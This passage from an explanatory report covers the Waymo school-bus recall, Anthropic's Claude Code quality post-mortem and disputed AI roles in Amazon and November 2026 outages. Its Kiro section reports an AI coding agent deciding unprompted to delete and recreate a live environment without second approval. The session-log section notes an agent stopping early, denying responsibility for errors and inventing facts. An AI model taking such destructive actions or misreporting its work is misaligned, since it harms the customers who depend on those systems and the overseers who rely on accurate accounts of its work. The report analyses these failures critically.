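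NHTSA also had the Austin letter. On 24 November, Topka, the head of the agency's defects office, sent Waymo an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), asking whether it had stopped operating at the requested times, had a software fix, and planned a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall on 2 December. The company announced it late on Friday 5 December, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), and filed the recall report, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

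All of the cars had received the new software three weeks earlier, so the recall changed nothing in them. It did put the mechanism of the failure and the dates of Waymo's internal decisions on the public record. In its statement to KSAT around the time of the announcement, Waymo had mentioned only a software issue that contributed to the incidents.

A manufacturer normally has to notify the owners of recalled vehicles. Waymo stated in its recall report that no notices were necessary because it owned all the vehicles. The rule informs people who buy and drive their own cars, but not a robotaxi's passengers or a child who crosses in front of one. A parent in Atlanta could learn the cause of the failure from the news or by looking up the report.

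Waymo's earlier public comments were less informative. In November 2025, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reported that co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana had called the September incident an "edge case", meaning an unusual situation at the limits of what a system can handle. But stopped school buses are common on weekday mornings, and by the time the article appeared, Waymo's engineers had traced the behaviour to a release that the whole driverless fleet was using.

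The regulator could demand much more than the public was told. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, required Waymo to provide, among other things:

- the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus
- the exact software version in use at each incident
- video from at least 30 seconds before each violation until at least 30 seconds after it, with the car's planned path and its predictions of what others would do
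- a brief explanation of the software's decision in each case
- the rules under which the software or a remote assistant could let the car proceed past a stopped bus

Waymo had until 20 January 2026 to answer NHTSA's questions, and failing to respond fully could cost it up to $27,874 per violation per day. The questions are a good list of what anyone would need to know to explain such a failure. But a company can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential, so the school district may not see Waymo's answers.

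### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The question about remote assistants soon became important. In March 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, published a preliminary account of one violation, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a collision.

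In this case the software stopped correctly and sent the right question to a human assistant, who wrongly answered "No". The software was not moving the car out of the way of a priority vehicle, so the November fix to its priorities could not have prevented this failure of human oversight. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not explain why the assistant gave that answer. Waymo could require the software to confirm independently that the signals are off before the car moves. That would catch some wrong answers, but it would also leave cars waiting behind parked buses whenever the software was unsure.

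Investigators had a record of the exact question and answer, and independent footage of the vehicles from cameras on the bus. They could therefore describe the violation precisely within two months.

The video also showed five other vehicles passing the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Human drivers break this law too, and Waymo's Safety Board had looked at how often they do so before it decided on the recall. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November updates had made the cars "better than human drivers in this important area". Even if that is true, it might not satisfy the district, because the law makes no exception for drivers who pass fewer stopped buses than average and the district had asked for a guarantee.

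### How much a clean record proves

Proofs like those for ACAS Xu are not feasible for a car in city traffic, so Waymo supports its general promise with statistics. In the simplest case, a fleet has driven n miles without a certain kind of event, such as a fatal crash. This limits how high the event's rate can plausibly be, though it does not show that the rate is zero.

Suppose the events happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving one mile without an event is 1 − r, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. For small r this is almost exactly e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that still fits the clean record, set this chance to 5%:

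e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996

r ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the fleet would have had more than a 95% chance of at least one event by now. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound.

In recent years, American roads have had roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. The table compares that rate with the upper bound for three clean records.

| Miles without a death | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Compared with the US rate |
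|---|---|---|
| 18 million | 16.7 | 14 times |
| 100 million | 3.0 | 2.5 times |
| 250 million | 1.2 | equal |

A fleet would thus need 250 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than average, or about 125 weeks of driving at two million miles a week. A single death would raise the bound to about 4.7/n and the requirement to almost 400 million miles. The death rate for human drivers also depends on where they drive. If the streets that robotaxis use have fewer deaths per mile than the national average, the fleet would need more miles to show that it is no worse than human drivers there.

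The rule holds only if the events are independent. Crashes that kill several people violate this assumption slightly, so it is safer to count fatal crashes than deaths. A software fault violates it badly, because every car running the same release may make the same mistake in the same situation.

### Waymo's crash figures

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they allow a comparison with fewer miles. NPR reported in December 2025 that Waymo claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians in the cities where it operates. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. According to NHTSA's files, Waymo had driven 100 million miles by July 2025. Even at its old pace of two million miles a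 week, it would have passed 200 million in summer 2026.

Waymo compares the crash rate over its "rider-only" miles, those driven without a human driver, with an estimate of how often people would have crashed on similar trips. The estimate is open to question because police never hear of many minor crashes and because robotaxis may avoid difficult roads or weather. Waymo also publishes the results itself, but NPR notes that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

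The reductions are also large enough that a substantial error would not eliminate them. If Waymo had estimated the human rate at twice its true value, an 82% reduction would shrink to 64%.

Raw crash counts are weak evidence against Waymo because they don't account for the miles each company drove. *California to Waymo* (2026), in the truckers' magazine Land Line, reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of 572 autonomous vehicle crashes in California in 2026. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times, reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the crash rate per million miles fell.

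### A good average and a repeated violation

Waymo answered questions about school buses by citing its overall safety record. In the December statement, Peña cited 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, which is equivalent to a 92% reduction. The defect could not have shown up in that figure, because none of the violations, including the 25 that the Austin and Atlanta districts had recorded by late November, had caused a collision.

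A separate accident in January 2026 does count in the pedestrian figures. A Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. The child had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between two vehicles. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 miles per hour, braked but still hit her, and she reported minor injuries. This collision may have been harder to avoid than any of the school bus violations.

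Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 illegal passes injures a child. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect over about seven weeks, and at that rate 10,000 would take about a century. Crash statistics would be far too slow to reveal the problem, so someone has to count the violations themselves.

Waymo argued in its recall report that a car's sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians and collisions remained fully functional while it passed a bus. This is a reasonable point, since the car could still detect children. But the stop arm exists because a child may run out from behind the bus before any driver can react, and working sensors do not shorten a car's braking distance.

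### Evidence from an earlier version

Waymo's mileage comes from many releases of its software, and strictly speaking, each release should have its own count. The fleet had driven 100 million miles before August 2025, when an update changed how it behaved at school buses. That release was in wide use for about nine weeks and drove about 18 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles would have shown only that its fatality rate was below 14 times the national average. Waymo replaces its software much too quickly for any release to collect 250 million miles.

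Discarding all earlier evidence after an update would be too strict, because most of the system stays the same. Old evidence still applies to any behaviour the update could not have affected, so a car's braking record still holds after it is repainted. But a new prediction method affects almost every decision in traffic, and evidence about those decisions needs checking again. The school bus case shows how hard it is to tell in advance which behaviours an update will affect, since a change in prediction activated an older feature in a situation it was not meant for.

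The long record is still evidence about Waymo's process for producing releases. If a company had issued 50 releases and none had caused a serious regression, the same rule would give an upper bound of 3/50, or 6%, for the chance that the next one will. This assumes the releases are similar and independent, so it would not cover a radical redesign. It also assumes no regressions, and Waymo has had at least one.

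A more direct check is to keep recordings of stopped buses and run every new release on them in simulation before it reaches the road. The requirement is clear enough for a program to mark most results. Simulation covers only the recorded situations, so the release should then go to a few cars first, while somebody counts violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo installed the November correction in stages, after what it calls successful validation.

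### Checking whether the remedy worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether a completed recall fixed the defect, and opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the recall failed. The agency had concluded that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. It also wants to know what caused the later incidents.

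The word "majority" is hard to interpret without numbers, because the weekly rate of incidents could have fallen or risen after the repair. About nine weeks passed between the wide rollout of the August release and the end of the repair. If NHTSA counted up to the opening of the query, the period after the repair included roughly 36 weeks of school. At an unchanged weekly rate, about 80% of the incidents would then have come after the repair. A real share of 55% would mean the weekly rate fell by more than two-thirds, while 95% would mean it rose nearly fivefold. The fleet also grew, which would produce more incidents even if the cars behaved equally well at each bus. Outsiders cannot do the calculation because NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on a website that covers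 AI failures.

Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This implies that citations continued for months after the fix.

Encounters with school buses are a better unit than miles for judging that claim. In January 2026, Peña said the cars safely handled thousands of such encounters every week (Education Week, 2026). If the weekly number was 3,000, the 12 citations linked to the defect came from about 21,000 encounters, or one citation per 1,750. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen to a tenth of that, or one per 17,500, Waymo would need 3 × 17,500 = 52,500 encounters without a citation. That would take more than 17 weeks of school, but less than three weeks had passed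 since the fix when Peña claimed that Waymo had outdone human drivers.

The period from the end of March to early November 2026 included about 20 weeks of school, which would be just enough. If Waymo's statement is accurate, and the districts and police were watching as closely as before, it is good evidence that the cars have improved. But a citation requires a camera or a witness and an authority that follows up, so the number of citations is only a lower limit on the number of violations. Waymo could publish the violations and encounters from its own records. A clean record since March also wouldn't show that the November 2025 remedy worked, because the improvement may have come from later updates or from better work by remote assistants.

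The Canadian car site EcoloAuto reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that Waymo also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and favoured further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time. Waymo has a point, since a recall describes one defect and one remedy. But frequent software changes are also a reason to keep checking after a recall is complete.

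In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, seven of them on 18 May. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second problem resembles the school bus defect, because in both cases the software ranked two legitimate aims in the wrong order. Waymo suspended freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles, began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

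On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the ban six days later. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department said these incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective action after incidents in May. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway service in its other markets.

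The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. The Austin school district had also asked for such evidence before the cars returned to the road, but it had no power to require it.

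## How Anthropic explained the fall in Claude Code's quality

Regulators could demand Waymo's records and ban its cars from freeways, but Claude Code's customers had no such powers. When the product got worse in spring 2026, they depended mostly on what Anthropic chose to publish. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post-mortem published on 23 April, traced weeks of complaints to three changes Anthropic had made.

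Claude Code is an agent that reads, writes and runs code on a programmer's computer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that individual developers and large engineering teams have adopted it since its launch in early 2025. Most customers in this case pay for a monthly subscription with usage limits.

In Claude Code, a language model such as Claude Opus 4.6 produces the text and commands. The software around it, which developers call a harness, controls what instructions the model receives, how much of the earlier conversation goes with each request, and how much reasoning is requested. Claude Code can therefore get worse while the model stays the same. Anthropic says this happened, and that companies calling its models directly through the programming interface (API) were not affected.

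### Three changes in seven weeks

| Change | In force | Models | Customers exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those who kept the default |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Potentially everyone using these models |

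These models can write out their reasoning before they answer. More reasoning usually improves the result, but it takes time and uses up the customer's allowance. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. On most tasks in Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but was much faster, so the company made it the default and told users in a dialog box. Customers soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium, and on 7 April the company reversed what it now calls "the wrong tradeoff". According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the reversal that day covered Team, Enterprise and API customers. The entry omits individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans, and the post-mortem gives no separate date for them.

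The second change was meant to save money and time. Anthropic's servers keep a temporary copy, or cache, of a conversation so that they don't have to process the whole conversation again for each new message. After an hour without activity the copy expires, and the next message is slow and expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an extreme case in which a customer returns to a conversation of 900,000 tokens (pieces of words) and uses up a large share of their allowance with one message. Anthropic planned to drop the old reasoning from the first request after such a break, then resume sending it in full.

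Because of a bug, Claude Code dropped the model's earlier reasoning from every later request as well. If a programmer came back from lunch and sent 20 requests, the model should have received its reasoning from the first 19 with the twentieth, but it would have received only the latest block. It still had a record of its changes but not of its reasons for them, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. Each deletion also altered the conversation, so the cached copy no longer matched and the servers had to reprocess more text. Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

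The third change was to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code sends to the model ahead of the user's request. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tends to write at length, so Anthropic told it to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of tests had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each one. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not explain why word limits would make code worse. A plausible reason is that an agent uses the text between tool calls to note what it has found and what to check next.

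### Why the complaints contradicted each other

Someone who had set the effort to high and started a new session for each task would have noticed no problem until 16 April. Someone who kept the default and left sessions idle over lunch could have had two problems at once between 26 March and 7 April. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three changes was in force, at least for customers who already had the high default back. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft whom Nolan quotes, complained of two weeks of sloppy work with the effort set to maximum. The lower default cannot explain that, but the reasoning bug could explain it if he had been resuming idle sessions. He had no way of knowing that the bug existed.

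Results also vary when nothing has changed. In a Hacker News thread with the same title as the post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one customer describes requesting nearly the same plan several times with the same settings. The first version was excellent, the next ones were far worse, and the last was about as good as the first. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from this normal variation.

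Each change got through testing for a different reason. Anthropic chose to lower the effort and accepted the small loss in intelligence that the tests had shown. The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and many employees were using a different build from the public one. Even when engineers tested the public build, an unrelated change to the way Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

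Anthropic calls idle sessions a "corner case", but they are normal for the software developer Willison (2026). In his blog post *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, he wrote that he had 11 of them open at the time and thought he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. Tests that never leave a session idle for an hour would miss much of his use of Claude Code.

### How many tasks it takes to see a small drop

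The word limits passed weeks of testing, which is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose the old version completes 80% of test tasks and the new one 77%. If each version attempts n separate tasks, the measured difference between them has a standard error (its typical random variation) of

√((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / n) = √(0.3371 / n)

With 500 tasks per version, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 percentage points, almost as large as the drop itself. By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, here 5.1 points. A real drop of 3 points would produce a measured difference that large only about one time in five.

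To detect the drop four times out of five, which statisticians call 80% power, it has to be as large as 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

0.03 = 2.80 × √(0.3371 / n)

n = 2.80² × 0.3371 / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

That is 2,900 tasks per version, or nearly 6,000 runs for each model. Detecting a fall to 70% would take only about 290 tasks per version. Anthropic does not report how many tasks its evaluations contain, or whether "3%" means percentage points. If it means 3% of the original score, the fall would be from 80% to 77.6%, and detecting it would take about 4,500 tasks per version.

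Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. If 6.5% of tasks succeed only with the old version and 3.5% only with the new one, the drop is again 3 points, but about 860 tasks are enough. Running more evaluations, however, produces more false alarms. Among 20 evaluations of a harmless change, on average one will show a "significant" difference by chance. Anthropic found the drop in one evaluation out of an unstated number, so the evidence against the word limits would be weak if the drop had not appeared in both models. Removing the limits was still sensible, since doing so had little downside.

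### The analysis of 6,852 sessions

The most detailed evidence from outside the company appeared in early April on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Nolan cautiously attributes the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* explains that Laurenzo had linked on LinkedIn to the GitHub account that posted it. A copy of the text, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), states that Claude wrote it from the logs of an engineer called Ben.

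The logs cover 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April 2026, mostly for demanding work such as graphics drivers. They show that the agent did less and less research before changing a file.

| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files it had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
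| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These are good measures because they count recorded actions and do not depend on anyone's memory or mood. Other figures in the analysis are weaker. For example, a script that detected the agent stopping early or denying responsibility for errors fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the engineer had written the script in response to those incidents, so the lack of earlier detections may show little more than that the script did not exist yet.

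The work also changed. In February the engineer ran one to three sessions at a time, and in March he ran five to ten or more, across ten projects. Logged requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341. New projects and less supervision could change how many files an agent reads. The model may have changed too. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so some of the good early work may have come from its predecessor.

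By the week of 23 February, the number of files read per edit had already fallen from 6.6 to 3.2. It later fell to 2.0, so about three-quarters of the drop came before 4 March, the date of the earliest change in the post-mortem. Even if Anthropic's account is completely accurate, it cannot explain most of what happened to this customer.

### What Anthropic said before the post-mortem

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News on 6 April as bcherny. The analysis had linked the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Cherny said the change affected only the display and had probably misled Claude when it analysed the logs. He named two other changes that could have reduced reasoning: the medium default, and "adaptive thinking", introduced on 9 February, which lets the model decide how long to reason about each request.

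He also said that the dialog box had let users opt out of medium effort. One customer replied that he had learned of the change only when the quality "nosedived", and that he had lost about a day of work as a result. Nolan adds that Pro subscribers using the desktop version or Cowork, a related product, could not change the default.

In a later reply, bcherny reported on five transcripts from another customer. Every session had requested high effort, so the default effort setting had not caused the problem. The model had done no reasoning in the places where it invented facts, such as a version number. bcherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some steps too little reasoning, and suggested turning it off. The customer did so and reported more poor results the same way.

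Some users noticed no decline. In the thread about the analysis, *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, several heavy users said they planned their work in small steps and it was going well. Another user pointed to a public tracker of Claude Code's performance that showed no problem. These reports are compatible with the post-mortem, because short, carefully planned tasks need less of the earlier reasoning, and a benchmark that starts a new session each time cannot trigger the bug.

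On 12 April, a customer complained in *Pro Max 5x quota exhausted in 1.5 hours despite moderate usage* (cmaster11, 2026). Cherny replied that expensive cache misses in idle sessions were among the main causes. Two days later, Nolan reported that Anthropic had declined to answer specific questions on the record about the complaints.

The post-mortem then confirmed that the quality had fallen, that the medium default was partly responsible, and that a bug had probably drained some customers' allowances. It did not confirm the most serious accusation, made by the analyst on Hacker News, that Anthropic reduced reasoning when its servers were busy and hid the reasoning so that nobody would notice. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. The analysis also gives the accusation little support, because after 8 March estimated reasoning was 17.7% shorter in the evening and at night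 than during American working hours, although it varied a lot from hour to hour.

The post-mortem does not mention adaptive thinking, which Cherny had identified as a likely cause of invented facts less than three weeks earlier. Customers cannot tell whether Anthropic investigated it and found nothing, or left it out because it was a feature of the model and the post was about the product. InfoQ notes that the post-mortem also omits Reddit users' finding that Claude Code passed work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. InfoQ also repeats a claim that the word limits stayed in the prompt after 20 April, but the phrases quoted as proof, such as "short and concise", are not the limits that Anthropic said it had removed.

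### A second post-mortem in seven months

Anthropic had explained a similar episode before, in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025), which described three bugs in the infrastructure that runs its models. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load between servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third, in a compiler for Google's chips, could make the system discard the most probable next word.

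Errors in a small share of requests can affect a large share of customers. If each request has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a customer who sends 50 requests has a 33% chance of getting at least one bad answer (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). In the actual incident, errors clustered because a conversation that started on the wrong server tended to stay there. Even so, about 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one misrouted message.

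Customers could use these figures to judge how likely it was that the bug had affected their work. The April post-mortem does not give the number of sessions that lost their reasoning, and it states that most customers stayed on medium effort without giving the share.

In September, Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations, and continuous ones on the systems customers use. A commenter in the thread on the April post-mortem asked why these had not caught the new problems. Anthropic did not say, but the September checks were meant to detect faulty servers, and in April the servers were handling Claude Code's requests as instructed.

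In September, Anthropic wrote that it never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Six months later it lowered Claude Code's default effort to make it respond faster. This was consistent with a promise about models, because Opus 4.6 itself did not change, but the distinction matters little to a customer who pays for finished code.

### The remedy and the new promises

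On 23 April, Anthropic reset the usage limits of all subscribers. The reset was quick and required no claims, but its value depended on where each customer was in the weekly cycle. One customer wrote that his recorded use had fallen from 25% of his allowance to 7%, which he thought poor compensation for two painful weeks. Someone who had just started a new week gained almost nothing. Another customer had already moved to a cheaper plan because of the problems and asked whether he would get anything. Others wanted refunds for extra usage they had bought, which the post-mortem does not mention.

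Anthropic also promised to change how it works:

- More employees will use exactly the same build as the public.
- The company will run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to the system prompt.
- Changes that could reduce intelligence will go out gradually, after a trial period.
- The automated code reviewer will see more of the surrounding code. In a repeat of the review with that code available, Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

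The evaluations address the word limits directly if they contain enough tasks. The shared build and the better reviewer would help with bugs like the one in March, though somebody still has to test a session after an hour's break. One commenter objected that code review cannot prevent a bad decision, and two of the three changes were decisions. A gradual release would help more with such decisions, because complaints would come from a known group of customers, whom Anthropic could compare with everyone else.

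Customers had also asked for information that would let them check for themselves. The analysis of the session logs proposed reporting how many reasoning tokens each request had used. A commenter wanted at least a notice whenever the system prompt changed. Anthropic set up an account on X to explain product decisions but did not commit to either request.

### What a provider's own account is worth

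Only Anthropic could have written this post-mortem. A customer who intercepted Claude Code's requests might have spotted the repeated instruction to delete reasoning, but would not have known that it was a mistake or which internal experiments had kept the engineers from noticing it. Anthropic's account gives dates, version numbers and the exact wording of the limits, which other developers can use to look for similar faults in their own products. Anthropic also admits that it made a poor decision and that several layers of review failed. These admissions, like Railway's, are credible because they go against the company's own interest.

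The omissions in Anthropic's explanation are harder to judge. The company chose which changes to investigate and which evaluations to report, and it published no data that would let anyone repeat the work. Readers have only the company's word for the claims that favor it, such as the statement that it never degrades its models on purpose. The session logs are a useful check because they come from someone with a different interest, and they suggest that something else had gone wrong, or at least changed, in February.

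The account also came late for anyone who needed to act on it. Customers who read the dialog box learned of the medium default when it took effect, but customers didn't learn of the reasoning bug until 28 days after it began and 13 days after the fix. The changelog entries for the two releases mention neither the deletion of reasoning nor its correction. A company that had shipped code written during the two weeks before the fix might have wanted to review it again, starting with work from resumed sessions. It needed its logs to find those sessions, and Claude Code deletes logs automatically unless the user changes a setting. The default retention period is 20 days according to the analysis, though a changelog entry suggests 30. If it was 20 days, more than a week of the affected sessions had already been deleted when the post-mortem appeared, and if it was 30, customers had two days before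 the first ones were deleted.

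## Outages in which AI's part was disputed

Anthropic accepted that its own changes had made Claude Code worse, but after some other failures, the people involved disagreed about whether AI had played any part. Examples include an interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 and a series of American outages in November 2026 that disrupted email, air travel and banking within five days.

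### Kiro and the deleted environment

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and software. One of its services went down in mid-December 2025, and in early 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had caused the outage. Amazon was both the provider and the deployer of Kiro, and its clients were the companies that use AWS.

TechRadar's *Recent AWS outages blamed on AI tools* summarises the newspaper's account, which came from four unnamed people. Engineers let Kiro resolve an issue on its own, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment (the servers and settings it was working on). Kiro had the same permissions as a human engineer, but its work did not go through the approval normally required for an engineer's work. Amazon replied the day after the newspaper's report.

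| | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Scope | At least two outages, both small | One service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions; a second event is "entirely false" |
| Cause | Kiro's decision to delete, with too much access and no second approval | A user's misconfigured access controls, not AI |
| Customers | No account of the effect on them | No inquiries |

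Cost Explorer shows customers what they are spending on AWS. Losing it for 13 hours in one region is a nuisance but doesn't take anyone's website down, so both sides could be right about the scale. The lack of inquiries is weak evidence that nobody noticed, since most people who find a cost chart unavailable will try again later.

In its reply, Amazon does not mention Kiro or deny that an agent deleted the environment. It argues that a misconfigured role (the set of permissions given to a person or program) caused the problem, and that the same thing could happen with any tool or with manual work. Its remedies include mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which is close to the approval that the newspaper's sources said was missing.

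AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but did not publish it, so customers apparently had to wait for a newspaper to explain the failure. Second-hand coverage then added some confusion. TechRadar opened its article by stating that Amazon had blamed its own AI tools, the opposite of Amazon's position. The article also appears to link AI to a much larger 15-hour outage in October 2025, with little evidence.

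### Wrong advice from an outdated page

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI-written code had caused several outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon denied this and said the newspaper had since corrected some of its claims. The company said its staff had reviewed a few unrelated outages from a single week, none of which involved AI-written code and only one of which involved an AI tool. In that case, according to Amazon, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki page.

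Amazon nevertheless calls the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems let a user's error have a broader impact than it should have. By the company's own account, at least four things went wrong. Nobody had updated the page, the tool based its advice on it, the engineer trusted the tool, and the systems let the mistake spread. Amazon chose the last of these as the cause. That makes sense when deciding what to repair, because better containment also limits mistakes that don't involve AI. But it is odd to call an outage unrelated to AI when wrong advice from an AI tool helped cause it.

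### Would it have happened without the AI?

Lawyers and accident investigators often begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without a given factor (the "but-for" test). The answer depends on what replaces the AI in the comparison. Amazon compares Kiro with a person or an ordinary tool in the same role and points out that either could have done the same damage. But the test is whether either would have, and an engineer with permission to delete a live environment may be much less likely to choose that way of fixing a fault.

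Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent deletes the environment in one of 100 such jobs and a human engineer in one of 2,000. If the agent would also make every deletion that the human would, the chance that a given deletion by the agent would not have happened with a human is

(p_agent − p_human) / p_agent = (0.01 − 0.0005) / 0.01 = 95%

If the agent's rate were one in 1,000, the probability that it made the difference would be only 50%. The agent probably made the difference only if it more than doubled the risk. Amazon has published neither rate and may well not know them.

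The 13-hour outage required both a role that allowed the deletion and a decision to delete, so removing either would have prevented it. "User error" and "AI error" can therefore both be accurate descriptions of the cause. Contributing causes like these don't have shares that add up to 100%, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other. A high figure for the agent would therefore not rule out user error.

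Another test is who set the AI's permissions, though this is more about responsibility than cause. Somebody at Amazon configured Kiro's role or accepted a default, and if the newspaper's sources are right, Amazon also let agents work without a second approval. Amazon owes its AWS customers an explanation whichever account is correct.

The distinction matters more to a company considering Kiro. If the only problem was the role, the company should check its roles. If the agent also chose a drastic repair for an ordinary fault, the company should expect that to happen again and restrict what the agent can do unsupervised. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the role, while readers can't judge the motives of unnamed sources. The agent's trace and the history of changes to its role would settle most of the dispute.

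### Five days in November 2026

On 18 November 2026 the Washington Sun reported that Wall Street executives and the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told members of Congress that rushed security patches were behind that week's outages. They said organisations were hurrying to fix the large numbers of security flaws that AI models had found. The report relies on three people familiar with private conversations, and Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) reproduces part of it. In *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that her own outlet had not verified the report.

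Vicens and Anand (2026) report in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee there was no indication so far that the outages were related. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, however, accepted that patches were sometimes causing short-term disruption.

These statements can both be true, because outages that did not cause one another may still share a contributing condition. Officials mainly wanted to rule out a coordinated attack, whereas the bank executives were reportedly describing a shared condition. Deciding whether that condition explains a particular outage requires evidence about the organisation affected.

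Microsoft has given the fullest account, and it denies that AI was involved. Its Microsoft 365 service, which includes email, failed on 12 November for almost 24 hours. In ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Charles Lamanna, an executive vice-president, names three main factors:

- A fix deployed in July had introduced a defect into the gateway servers, which handle traffic for Microsoft 365. It caused no trouble for more than three months, and load tests missed it because they used weaker hardware and different traffic.
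- About 15 hours before the outage, the Teams chat service switched to the same gateway. This is a routine measure, but it increased the load.
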